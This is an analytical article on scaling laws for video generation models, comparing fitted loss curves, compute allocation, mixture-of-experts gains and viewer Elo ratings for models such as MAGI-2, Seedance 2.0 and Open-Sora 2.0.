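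Measured curves for video are somewhat steeper. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) fitted an exponent of 0.154 to models of driving footage in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?* Yin and colleagues, and Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Chimera*, fitted separate exponents for model size and data. Using a formula explained below, these combine to 0.152 and 0.180, respectively.

| Fit | α | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | By 1,000 times |
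|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.100 | 21% | 50% |
| Yin and colleagues | 0.152 | 30% | 65% |
| Besnier and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | 66% |
| Ge and colleagues, video | 0.180 | 34% | 71% |

The exponents are surprisingly close, given that the studies used different footage and network designs. But the largest video training run used to estimate each one would cost only about $800 to $2,500, at $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation.

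### Two early fits

Yin and colleagues published the first detailed scaling laws for video models two years ago. They trained models of 17 million to 260 million parameters on 2 billion to 12 billion tokens and found that video models are unusually sensitive to two training settings, the batch size (how much data the program processes before each adjustment) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is). They therefore fitted formulas for the best settings before fitting the loss.

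They tested the result on two larger models. The forecast was off by 0.03 percent for a model with 1.07 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, and by 0.15 percent for the 719-million-parameter model trained with 5.85 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The second run was a real extrapolation, because it used about 100 times as much compute as the largest budget in their fit for the best model size.

A scaling law depends on the training settings as well as the type of model. Using fixed settings instead of tuned ones, with the same method, raised the exponent for model size from 0.32 to 0.41, lowered the exponent for data from 0.29 to 0.25, and lowered the loss floor from 0.4856 to 0.4783. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the optimal model size under the tuned law is about 40 percent smaller than under the fixed-settings law.

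Tencent used its scaling-law fits for HunyuanVideo to choose a model size and amount of training data rather than to forecast loss. The fits pair a 13-billion-parameter model with about 740 billion image tokens and 920 billion video tokens, for a total of roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP excluding attention. Tencent noted that these figures cover only the first, low-resolution stage of image and video training. It left the later stages, which use many more tokens per clip, for future work, and it didn't compare the finished model's loss with a forecast.

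### A forecast for driving video

Besnier and colleagues wanted to know how best to use a fixed collection of 5,500 hours of driving footage. They trained more than 200 models in 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Each model received the first frame of a 25-frame clip and learned to generate the rest. They then fitted three scaling laws to the results.

The first gives the loss after 10 million training clips, with *N* in millions of parameters:

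*L*(*N*) = 0.0595 + 0.1041 × *N*<sup>−0.2125</sup>

The second describes how each model improves with longer training. Its exponent averages 0.74 and shows no trend with size, but the level at which a model stops improving falls from 0.147 for the smallest to 0.078 for the largest. The third law covers compute, with *C* in trillions of FLOP:

*L*(*C*) = 0.0522 + 0.5955 × *C*<sup>−0.154</sup>

The exponent for training length is more than three times the exponent for size, and the study concludes that longer training is the fastest way to improve a model of fixed size. After 10 million clips, though, the 1.1-billion-parameter model has little loss left that longer training could remove, so the steeper exponent helps little. According to the fits, doubling its training length would lower the loss by about 0.0019, while doubling its size would lower it by about 0.0032. Either change doubles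 the compute.

The compute law predicted a loss of 0.0753 for a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times larger than any model used to fit the law. The actual loss was 0.0781. Besnier and colleagues report the error as 3.6 percent and conclude that the laws extrapolate well.

That is too generous, because more than two-thirds of the forecast loss was the floor, which scaling does not reduce. The model had 12 percent more reducible loss than forecast, even though it trained on 12 million clips instead of the planned 10 million. The step from 1.1 billion to 9 billion parameters was forecast to lower the loss by 0.0075 but lowered it by only 0.0047. On the fitted curve, a loss of 0.0781 takes about 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which is about 40 percent of the roughly 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP the run used.

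The gap likely arose because training became unstable and the team cut the learning rate to a tenth after 3.2 million clips, which departed from the recipe behind the fit. If this explains the whole gap, better tuning would close it, but a single large run can't rule out that the curve itself flattens. A fit to the finished run suggests the loss would eventually settle at 0.0748, within 1 percent of the forecast. The study presents this as confirmation, but it isn't, because the forecast was for the loss after 10 million clips, not after unlimited training.

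### Dividing a budget between size and data

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. To compare these options, researchers give size and data a term each:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *A* / *N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*b*</sup>

The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training data. Since *C* ≈ 6*ND*, doubling *N* at a fixed budget halves *D*. The best split is the point where a slightly larger model would lower the size penalty by exactly as much as it raised the data penalty. Solving for that point gives

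*N* ∝ *C*<sup>*b*/(*a*+*b*)</sup>, *D* ∝ *C*<sup>*a*/(*a*+*b*)</sup>, reducible loss ∝ *C*<sup>−*ab*/(*a*+*b*)</sup>

If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, model size and data both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute should go to a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the tokens.

Ge and colleagues, at Adobe, fitted this formula to 30 video models trained from scratch on five-second clips at 180p. They used a mixture-of-experts design and counted only active parameters:

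*L*(*N*, *D*) = 0.124 + 8.07 / *N*<sup>0.330</sup> + 145.2 / *D*<sup>0.394</sup>

The fit reproduced held-out final losses with a median error of 0.49 percent. The best model size grows with training compute as *C*<sup>0.544</sup>, and two other ways of fitting the same family of models gave exponents of 0.555 and 0.564. For images, the three methods gave 0.48 to 0.52. Ge and colleagues suggest that video needs relatively more parameters because the network has to track objects and camera movement as well as appearance. The difference between video and images is uncertain, because when they repeated the video fit on random subsets of the models, 80 percent of the exponents fell between 0.47 and 0.80.

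The table uses their video formula to show the effect of using 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train a model that is one quarter or four times the optimal size.

| Active parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 billion | 456 billion | 0.0158 | 0.1398 |
| 1.5 billion (best) | 114 billion | 0.0140 | 0.1380 |
| 5.8 billion | 29 billion | 0.0159 | 0.1399 |

Either mistake raises the total loss by only about 1.3 percent, but it raises the reducible loss by 12 or 13 percent, and making that up would take about twice the compute.

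Chickering and colleagues trained six image models of 60 million to 2 billion parameters with up to about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The best ratio was about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. They report that doubling this ratio at the same compute is "nearly free" because it raises the loss by less than 0.5 percent. That percentage is also of the total loss, so if the floor is as high as in the Adobe fit, a 0.5 percent increase could be equivalent to losing as much as a quarter of the compute. The same fit suggests, however, that the true penalty for doubling the ratio is far smaller. Training on too little data raises the loss much more, so the smaller model is the safer choice for a developer who is unsure of the best ratio, and it is also cheaper to serve.

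The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on what the developer is trying to optimise. Chickering and colleagues found that developers should put more of each extra FLOP into data to optimise FID, a common image-quality score, and more into parameters to optimise CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption. The best ratio also rose with resolution, from about 165 tokens per parameter at 256 by 256 pixels to 247 at 768 by 768. Movie Gen's published recipe works out at roughly 300 tokens per parameter, and MAGI-2's reported figures at 143 per active parameter. These ratios are only loosely comparable, because tokens cover different amounts of picture in different models.

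Fits of loss against compute that roughly agree at small budgets diverge badly at large ones. The next table extrapolates three of these fits. Its middle row uses the compute estimated earlier for Movie Gen, Meta's 30-billion-parameter model.

| Compute | Tencent's fit | Yin and colleagues | Ge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 2.8 billion | 0.8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 52 billion | 23 billion | 118 billion |
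| 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 365 billion | 213 billion | 2.2 trillion |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the networks were initialized. Tencent began with networks already trained on images, as did Yin and colleagues, while the Adobe team started from scratch. Besnier and colleagues warn that starting from a pretrained network may bias the measured scaling.

Whether a billion-dollar run would have enough footage also depends on which fit is used. By the 6*ND* rule, a model with 213 billion parameters could train on about 550 trillion tokens, or 6.8 million hours of 720p video at 81 million tokens an hour. With the same compute, a model with 2.2 trillion active parameters could train on only 53 trillion tokens, or about 650,000 hours. The Cosmos clips total at most 1.7 million hours, which would be far too little for the first model unless footage were repeated, but might be enough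 for the second.

### When footage runs short

Video models can train on the same footage many times with little increase in loss. Besnier and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model in several runs of 12.5 million clips each, drawing the clips from smaller and smaller parts of a 5,500-hour collection. The loss was 0.0939 with the full collection and 0.0980 with only 55 hours, when each clip came up about 200 times. It rose sharply only at 5.5 hours, or nearly 2,000 repeats. The researchers suspect that the fresh noise in each pass makes repetition tolerable.

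They call repetition below about 200 passes harmless. The loss rose by 0.0041, which is small for a hundredfold cut in footage but still about 70 percent of the 0.0058 reduction they got by going from 135 million to 296 million parameters. The test also used a small model, and larger ones can memorise more.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula that includes this danger. It separates the tokens a model processes, *T*, from the unique tokens in the collection, *U*, and adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the details of its training examples instead of general patterns. In simplified notation:

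*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *a* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *b* / *T*<sup>β</sup> + *c* × *N*<sup>γ</sup> / *U*<sup>δ</sup>

The last term grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data, *U*. Longer training reduces the third term toward zero but doesn't change the last one. The best model size is therefore finite even with unlimited compute, and is proportional to *U*<sup>δ/(α+γ)</sup>. A developer who has reached that size can improve the model only by finding new footage or changing the method.

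The driving study does not show where that limit lies for video, because it varied the amount of unique footage for only one model size. To find the limit, researchers would have to repeat the test with several model sizes and see whether the largest model stops being the best as the amount of unique footage shrinks.

### Mixture of experts as a shift in the curve

A mixture of experts adds parameters while leaving the arithmetic per token nearly unchanged. If this works, the sparse model reaches a lower loss than a dense model with the same training compute. Researchers express the advantage as dense-equivalent compute, the amount a dense model would need to match the sparse model's loss. If the sparse model is worth *k* times its own compute, its curve is

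*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *A* × (*kC*)<sup>−α</sup>

A constant *k* shifts the curve sideways without changing α. With the driving study's exponent, a *k* of 3.4 would remove 17 percent of the reducible loss at every budget. Increasing compute tenfold would still remove 30 percent of the reducible loss.

In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested sparse models on video for robots. Their model with 13 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active, had a clearly lower loss throughout training than a dense model with 1.3 billion. A larger sparse model, with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, came close to the loss of a dense model with 14 billion. If both processed the same data, the dense model used up to 4.7 times as much arithmetic on its parameters. This ratio overstates *k* if a smaller dense model, trained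 for longer, could have reached the same loss with less compute.

Going from 64 to 128 experts with 1.4 billion active parameters improved results substantially, but going from 128 to 256 helped little, and the team settled on 128. At 13 billion total parameters, 128 small experts did better than 64 larger ones, even though the larger experts used slightly more arithmetic per token.

Ma and colleagues also trained models of up to 120 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, and describe the results as predictable scaling. They compared the models after equal numbers of training steps, where the largest had used about eight times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest, so its better performance was expected. They stopped these runs early and fitted no formula. The experiment therefore supports the claim that large sparse video models train stably, but gives little evidence of how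 efficiently they use compute.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured *k* for image models in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations*. They trained text-to-image models with 170 million to 1.1 billion active parameters and 16 to 512 experts. They also trained dense models of several sizes and estimated how much compute a dense model would need to match each sparse one, extrapolating the dense models' loss curve where necessary. With ordinary training, the loss stopped improving beyond about 128 experts, and a dense model would need an estimated 2.6 times as much compute, on average, to match a 512-expert model.

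They suspected that the experts had too little to specialise in. The network's internal description of an image was poor in meaning, so images of quite different things went to many of the same experts. Liu and colleagues added a second training goal that pulls this description towards that of a separate, already trained image-recognition network. Images of different classes then shared far fewer experts, the medium and larger models kept improving up to 512 experts, and *k* rose to 3.4. (The dense models in this comparison had the same extra goal, so the increase isn't just the benefit of the goal itself.)

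The advantage of sparse models depends on the metric. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues matched models by FID instead of loss, and the sparse models equaled dense ones trained with only about twice as much compute. Sparse experts are one of several ways to improve compute efficiency. Ge and colleagues report that the dense version of their network used compute 1.7 times as efficiently as a comparable model based on Alibaba's Wan 2.1, and that the complete system, with experts and other changes, was 7.3 times as efficient.

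### From images to video

If *k* were 3.4 for MAGI-2, its roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of pre-training would be roughly equivalent to Movie Gen's compute. There are several reasons to doubt that this figure for images applies to MAGI-2.

The recognition network that helped the image experts specialise works on still pictures, so it can tell a dog from a car but provides little information about how either one moves. Liu and colleagues leave open what a suitable equivalent for video would be. They also don't know whether the benefit continues above 1.1 billion active parameters, and MAGI-2 has 28 billion.

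Adding experts does not reduce the compute used for attention, which is a much larger share of the total for long clips than for images. A reduction measured on images would therefore apply to a smaller share of the compute for long clips.

The allocation rules may change as well. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a video token probably carries less new information than an image token. Chickering and colleagues found a higher ratio of tokens to parameters for high-resolution images, where each token also carries less information, which suggests that video should need more tokens per parameter too. The Adobe fits, however, favour larger models for video as budgets grow. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns the ratio at a given budget and the second concerns how it changes with budget, but together they make it hard to derive allocation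 rules for video from image experiments.

### Losses on different scales

The three video fits put the loss floor at 0.486, 0.124 and 0.052. The loss is a squared error in the autoencoder's compressed representation, so its scale depends on the autoencoder. The floor for the driving models is about a ninth of the floor for Yin and colleagues' models, but this doesn't mean the driving models are nine times better.

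Losses aren't always comparable even when models share an autoencoder. The Adobe and driving models both use Wan 2.1's autoencoder, but their loss floors differ by a factor of more than two. The driving models receive the first frame, which makes the rest easier to predict, and the two teams sampled noise levels differently. Some noise levels are much harder than others, so a developer can lower the average loss just by training and testing more often on the easy ones.

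Noise weighting affects the exponent too. When Chickering and colleagues split their loss into ten bands of noise, each band followed a power law with its own exponent. The combined exponent blends these according to how often each band comes up. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025), which estimates the floor directly instead of fitting it, reports an exponent of only 0.014 with a different weighting. At that exponent, ten times the compute removes 3 percent of the reducible loss.

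When a study uses the same data, autoencoder and weighting throughout, the loss is still a good guide to which model has learned more. A lower loss does not necessarily mean that viewers will notice a difference.

### Stretching a curve to a billion dollars

The forecast for the 9-billion-parameter driving model assumed 1.438 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Extending the curve to 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of about 490,000, which is like predicting the result of a billion-dollar run from one that would cost about $2,000. The other two video fits would have to be extended even further, while the largest image runs are closer to that scale.

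| Study | Largest compute | Stretch to 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, video | 5.85 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.2 million times |
| Ge and colleagues, video | 9.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 740,000 times |
| Besnier and colleagues, video | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 490,000 times |
| Chickering and colleagues, images | 10<sup>22</sup> | 70,000 times |

Taken at face value, the driving law predicts a loss of 0.0552 at 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would remove about 87 percent of the reducible loss it predicted for the 9-billion-parameter model. But this prediction is so close to the fitted floor of 0.0522 that it depends mostly on the floor, which is the part of the curve hardest to estimate from small models because none of their losses comes near it.

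The next table shows how loosely the data constrain it. The middle row is the published law. The other two rows have a slightly lower and a slightly higher floor, each with an exponent chosen so that the curve matches the published one at 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

| Floor | α | Loss at 10<sup>18</sup> | At 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | At 10<sup>21</sup> | At 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
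| 0.0480 | 0.140 | 0.1227 | 0.0941 | 0.0765 | 0.0523 |
| 0.0522 | 0.154 | 0.1227 | 0.0936 | 0.0765 | 0.0552 |
| 0.0560 | 0.171 | 0.1227 | 0.0930 | 0.0765 | 0.0580 |

Across that thousandfold range, neither alternative differs from the published curve by more than 0.7 percent, which is about the size of the errors in such fits. At 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one is about 5 percent above the published curve and the other about 5 percent below. The curve with the steepest exponent, which looks the most promising for scaling, has the highest loss at that point. An exponent is therefore of little use for long-range forecasts unless the loss floor is reported with it.

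Chickering and colleagues had the same problem with image models. They tried to fit the formula with separate terms for model size and data, but their measurements couldn't determine its coefficients, so they reported no result from it. Their estimate of 200 tokens per parameter comes from simpler methods that don't require fitting the whole loss surface.

All of these extrapolations also assume that the training recipe keeps working at larger scales. The driving study needed a new learning rate after an eightfold increase in model size, and this problem alone was enough to lose more than half the benefit of the compute. Commercial developers have presumably fitted curves at scales much closer to the frontier. MAGI-2's pre-training alone used about 700 times as much compute as the forecast for the driving model assumed, and a few smaller runs with the same recipe would give Sand.ai a far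 better basis for predicting its next model than the public studies do.

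## How viewer ratings change with scale, and how much compute explains

In February 2024 OpenAI published video clips generated by Sora at a base level of training compute, at 4 times that level and at 32 times. The clips used the same prompt and random starting noise, so any difference between them came from the network. OpenAI wrote that quality "improves markedly" with compute, and the clips support this.

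The demonstration is weak evidence of how large the return is. OpenAI gave no scores and no figure for the base compute, so nobody can place the clips on a curve. The clips also cover only one prompt, which OpenAI chose. OpenAI described them as samples "as training progresses", which suggests that they come from three points in one run rather than from three fully trained models. If so, the comparison probably overstates the benefit of extra compute. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the result, and a network stopped 1/32 of the way through its schedule hasn't had that benefit. That network is also larger than a developer would choose for so little compute.

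With the exponent from the driving study, 32 times the compute would remove about 41 percent of the reducible loss. If Sora's loss fell by a similar share, a drop of that size can make an obvious difference to viewers, at least when the original clips are poor. Another 32-fold increase may or may not be as visible in a model that already makes good clips.

OpenAI also credited improvements to two changes that don't require a larger training run. Training on videos in their original shape improved the framing, whereas a version of the model trained on square crops sometimes left the subject partly out of the picture. More descriptive captions improved overall quality.

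### From votes to ratings

Answering the question with numbers takes many viewers. The two best-known sources are Arena (2026), a voting site founded by researchers from UC Berkeley, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On both, users compare two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and vote for the better one. The site then converts the votes into Elo ratings. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted share of votes for A is

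*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

| Gap in points | Share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula can also convert a vote share into a rating gap. If viewers prefer A in 71 of 100 votes, the gap is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(71/29), or about 156 points.

Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. In mid-2026, Seedance 1.5 pro had exactly 1,000 points and no margin of error on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which suggests that the company fixed this model's rating and measured the others against it.

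Gaps between models don't always carry over from one board to another either. Lightricks, a software company, sells its LTX-2.3 model in a Fast and a Pro version. Fast led Pro by 18 points on the mid-2026 board, but Pro led by 49 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, from late November. The margins of error are 10 to 16 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Artificial Analysis probably changed the prompts or the settings.

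Ratings also change over time within a single leaderboard. Arena gave Seedance 2.0 a preliminary 1,450 points (±15) in April 2026 and 1,480 on 1 December. Over the same months, its lead over Veo 3.1 with audio grew from 81 points to 116, which raises the predicted rate at which viewers prefer it from 61 to 66 percent. Unless one of the companies changed its model, the difference comes from changes in the voters, their prompts and the other models on the leaderboard.

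Sound can greatly change the rating gap between two models. On Artificial Analysis' boards in mid-2026, Seedance 2.0 led the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 by 118 points with sound, which corresponds to viewers preferring it 66 percent of the time. Without sound, it led by 23 points, or 53 percent. A single rating therefore combines several abilities, and extra compute may improve some much more than others.

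### What MAGI-2 gained over its Preview

Sand.ai's two MAGI-2 models are probably the best public pair for estimating the return to compute. The company has disclosed both models' active parameters and the approximate ratio of their training data, and Artificial Analysis rates both. According to Sand.ai's *MAGI-2*, the flagship averages 1,150.3 points on four tasks: video from text and video from a still image, each with and without sound. The Preview averages 998.5. The gap of 151.8 points predicts that viewers prefer the flagship about 71 percent of the time. (Sand.ai's bar chart starts at 950 points, so the flagship's bar is about four times as tall as the Preview's.)

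The flagship used roughly 14 times as much training compute as the Preview, before attention. Fourteen is 10<sup>1.146</sup>, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute is

151.8 ÷ 1.146 ≈ 132 points

At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the odds of winning a vote by 2.1. A model with ten times the compute of another would get 68 percent of the votes, and one with a hundred times would get 82 percent.

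Including attention lowers the compute ratio if both models trained on clips of the same length, because attention makes up a larger share of the Preview's total compute. If the flagship trained on much longer clips, its attention compute can push the ratio above 14. The table assumes that the Preview trained on ten-second clips, the only length it generates, and that both models use tokens of 32 by 32 pixels.

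| Assumption about the flagship | Compute relative to the Preview | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Attention left out for both models | 14 times | 132 |
| Ten-second clips, same width and depth as the Preview | 8 times | 167 |
| Ten-second clips, larger width and depth | 11 times | 146 |
| Thirty-second clips, larger width and depth | 20 times | 117 |

Chance explains little of the gain. If each of the four ratings has a margin of 15 points, as is typical on this board, the difference between the two averages has a margin of about 11.

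Sand.ai changed more than compute. It describes the flagship as a larger base model "paired with targeted post-training and 1080p upscaling", and viewers vote on the output of the whole system, so their votes don't isolate the effect of compute.

Upscaling probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. *MAGI-2 Preview* describes a refiner that already brought the earlier model's clips up to 1080p, so any gain the flagship got from upscaling must come from a better upscaler. Resolution also seems to have only a limited effect on viewer ratings. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis rated the 1080p version of Kling 3.0 only 6 points above the 720p version, and the gap for Kling 3.0 Omni was 18 points. Seedance 2.0 led Arena in April with 720p clips against rivals at 1080p.

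Post-training is a much more serious rival explanation. Meta's fine-tuned version of Movie Gen beat the pre-trained one by 35 percentage points on overall quality. If ties count as half a win each, the fine-tuned version got 67.5 percent of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of 127 Elo points. Meta got nearly as large a gain from a tiny amount of fine-tuning as Sand.ai got from all its changes together.

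If the flagship's post-training was worth 127 points more than whatever post-training the Preview had, that would leave 25 points for 14 times the compute, or 22 points per tenfold increase. If post-training helped both models equally, the return to compute could be the full 132 points per tenfold. Sand.ai hasn't published enough to choose between these values. It reports "steady drops in validation loss" from scaling, which supports some return to compute, but it gives no loss figures that would help separate the two effects.

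The training footage also changed. DoNews reports in *MAGI-2* that Sand.ai tried to keep difficult material in the pre-training data, such as several people interacting, frequent cuts and on-screen text, so that it would rely less on post-training to fix basic faults. Tripling the tokens with this footage may have helped more than tripling the Preview's data would have, but Sand.ai hasn't said how much the mix changed.

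The prompts could also have affected the ratings. *MAGI-2 Preview* explains that the earlier model works from long, structured captions and that Sand.ai supplies instructions for a language model to expand users' prompts. If Artificial Analysis sent short prompts to the Preview without this step, viewers would have rated videos worse than the model can produce.

*Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MAGI-2 tied for first place on Artificial Analysis' image-to-video board, with 1,163 points, within a day of its launch. By the earlier estimates, the difference in training compute between MAGI-2 and the Preview would cost only about $1.3 million at $2 per H100-hour. The rating gain over the Preview would be remarkable for that money if compute produced all of it, and still good if compute produced half.

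### Size or footage in Seedance 2.0

ByteDance's engineers disagreed about how large to make Seedance 2.0 before they trained it. Cheng reports that Zeng Yan, who leads the Seedance model, told her manager in late 2025 that she still wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some of her colleagues thought that jumping to 200 or 300 billion was too aggressive. Training resources were tight, and a model of around 100 billion seemed a safer first step.

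A senior executive at the dinner said the company could find the resources. ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, then held a final internal review, where Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, and the head of visual generation, Zhou Chang, backed Zeng. Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 and took first place on Arena.

A person familiar with the decision told 36Kr that the model succeeded only because Zeng had insisted on a large enough model and sufficiently rich training data. This is the best available testimony for the importance of size, yet the person gave data as much credit. Most of the people 36Kr spoke to seem to have put data first, since Cheng describes it as the element "widely regarded as the most critical".

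ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but used almost none of its videos. Instead, it bought film and television footage and had language models break it down into scripts and storyboards. The team chose films with a lot of running and jumping for movement, recorded video games, and used specialist footage to teach the model about indoor spaces. Several dozen people would be a relatively large evaluation team at a leading start-up, but Seedance has more than 1,000. The algorithm team has only about a dozen core engineers.

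The developer with the best hardware doesn't always win. Seedance 2.0 trained on less advanced GPUs than its foreign rivals. Cheng said those rivals had generally moved to large clusters of Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. A Seed employee said the team strongly emphasized data and architecture. But the run didn't necessarily use less compute, because a developer can use more of the weaker chips or run them for longer.

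With the same number of tokens and the same share of active parameters, a 200-billion-parameter model takes about twice as much compute to train as a 100-billion one. At MAGI-2's rate of 132 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is probably too high, doubling compute adds about 40 points, meaning viewers would prefer the larger model 56 percent of the time. Seedance 2.0 was 211 points ahead of Seedance 1.5 pro on Artificial Analysis' mid-2026 leaderboard for video with sound, so by this rough estimate, choosing 200 billion parameters over 100 billion would explain less than a fifth of the gap.

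ByteDance hasn't disclosed the size of version 1.5, so the whole jump from that version could involve far more than a doubling of compute. At the same rate, compute would have to grow about 39-fold to produce all 211 points by itself. That is possible, but the team also changed the data and added new kinds of input, so the gain need not have come from compute alone.

ByteDance's own expert ratings show where the model improved. *Seedance 2.0* gives average scores from 1 to 5 for video generated from text:

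| Measure | Seedance 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 2.39 | 3.75 | 1.36 |
| Following audio instructions | 2.69 | 3.56 | 0.87 |
| Following video instructions | 2.59 | 3.43 | 0.84 |
| Match between sound and picture | 2.91 | 3.75 | 0.84 |
| Audio quality | 2.88 | 3.63 | 0.75 |
| Aesthetics | 3.19 | 3.67 | 0.48 |

Motion improved most. The share of clips with usable motion (a score of at least 3) rose from 47 to 98 percent, while the share with usable aesthetics stayed at about 97 percent. The running and jumping footage could explain the improvement, but so could a larger model, if Ge and colleagues are right that tracking moving objects takes more parameters. Both explanations predict better motion, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

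The benefits of size and data may also depend on each other. In the loss formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, enlarging the model shrinks only the size term. A developer with too little footage would therefore gain little from 200 billion parameters, and one with a small model would not get the full benefit of a rich collection. This fits Zeng's insistence on both. But the formula measures data only in tokens and has no term for how well the footage was chosen or labelled.

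The architecture also contributed, though less to this version. ByteDance had already switched from an extended image model to a diffusion transformer before Seedance 1.0, and that wasn't enough to catch up with Kling or Veo.

### Open-Sora 2.0 on a budget of $200,000

*Open-Sora 2.0* is the best-known evidence that a developer can do well with little compute. The Singapore-based company HPC-AI Tech released the model in March 2025 and put the cost of one full training run at $199,600, at $2 per H200-hour. *Open-Sora 2.0* breaks this down by stage:

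| Stage | Clips | Most GPUs at once | GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 224 | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| Text and image to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 192 | 384 | $18,400 |
| Text and image to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 192 | 1,536 | $73,700 |

The team measured peak utilisation of 36 to 38 percent, which gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This is close to the estimate for the MAGI-2 Preview and about 1/24 of the Movie Gen estimate.

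Most of the saving came from training mainly at low resolution. A 129-frame clip trains 40 times more slowly at 768 pixels than at 256, so the team taught the model motion at low resolution and kept the final, high-resolution stage short. The team found that this final stage worked better when the model was given a still image and only had to animate it.

Open-Sora 2.0 did very well on the usual tests. On VBench, an automated benchmark for short videos, the project's gap to OpenAI's Sora shrank from 4.52 points with version 1.2 to 0.69 with version 2.0. Ten professional evaluators also compared clips from 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. The team used the first clip each model produced, so that nobody could select the best ones. The evaluators judged visual quality, prompt following and motion, and Open-Sora 2.0 beat leading models such as HunyuanVideo, Runway Gen-3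 Alpha and Luma Ray2 on at least two of the three.

The $200,000 doesn't cover some expensive work by other companies. HPC-AI Tech started from FLUX, an open image model with 11 billion parameters that it did not pay to train. It also used Tencent's autoencoder and other companies' captioning models. FLUX is still part of the finished system. By default, it generates a still image from the prompt and Open-Sora 2.0 animates it, so some of the visual quality that evaluators admired came directly from FLUX. A fair comparison with Movie Gen would have to include the cost of training FLUX, which isn't public.

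**Could VBench detect the remaining gap?** Probably not reliably. A comparison of the project's earlier versions gives some idea of the scale. *Open-Sora* (2024) lists a quality score, a semantic score for how well the video matches the prompt, and a total for each version:

| Version | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 78.82 | 64.28 | 75.91 |
| 1.1 | 77.74 | 67.36 | 75.66 |
| 1.2 | 81.35 | 73.39 | 79.76 |

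The totals are consistent with a weight of 80 percent for quality and 20 percent for how well the video matches the prompt (the semantic score). A model that equaled Sora on quality but trailed it by 3.45 points on the semantic score would therefore be only 0.69 points behind in total. Version 1.1 matched prompts better than version 1.0 by a similar amount, yet its total was lower. Viewers who care whether a video shows what they asked for might weigh the two scores differently.

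HPC-AI Tech credits the model's high VBench score to starting from a FLUX image. This is a legitimate way to make better videos, but it raises the score without improving how well the video network has learned motion.

The test with human evaluators couldn't detect a small gap either. With 100 prompts, a preference rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, or about 70 Elo points, even if all ten evaluators agree on every pair. Open-Sora 2.0 could have tied a rival in this test while actually trailing it by half as many Elo points as MAGI-2 gained over its Preview.

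Open-Sora 2.0 doesn't seem to have a current rating. It is missing from Artificial Analysis' list of open models and from the models that Arena names in its overview. The models it came close to have fallen far in the rankings. On 1 December 2026, Arena ranked Sora 48th of 51 models and Luma Ray2 49th. Sora has at most 1,207 points, because it ranks below P-Video, which has 1,207. The leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, has 1,541. That gap implies that viewers would choose it over Sora at least 87 percent of the time.

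Open-Sora 2.0 shows that the cost of reaching a given quality falls quickly once others have published good models and methods. More compute might still have helped its developer, HPC-AI Tech. In a side experiment, the team switched to an autoencoder that compresses each frame much more, which made generation over ten times as fast but the videos worse. The team wrote that it lacked the compute to train this version to full convergence.

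### Why a chart of ratings against compute won't work

Too few developers disclose their training compute to plot every model's rating against it and fit a line. For example, Grok Imagine 1.0 reached first place on Artificial Analysis' boards at its launch, but *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that xAI disclosed nothing about how it had built the model.

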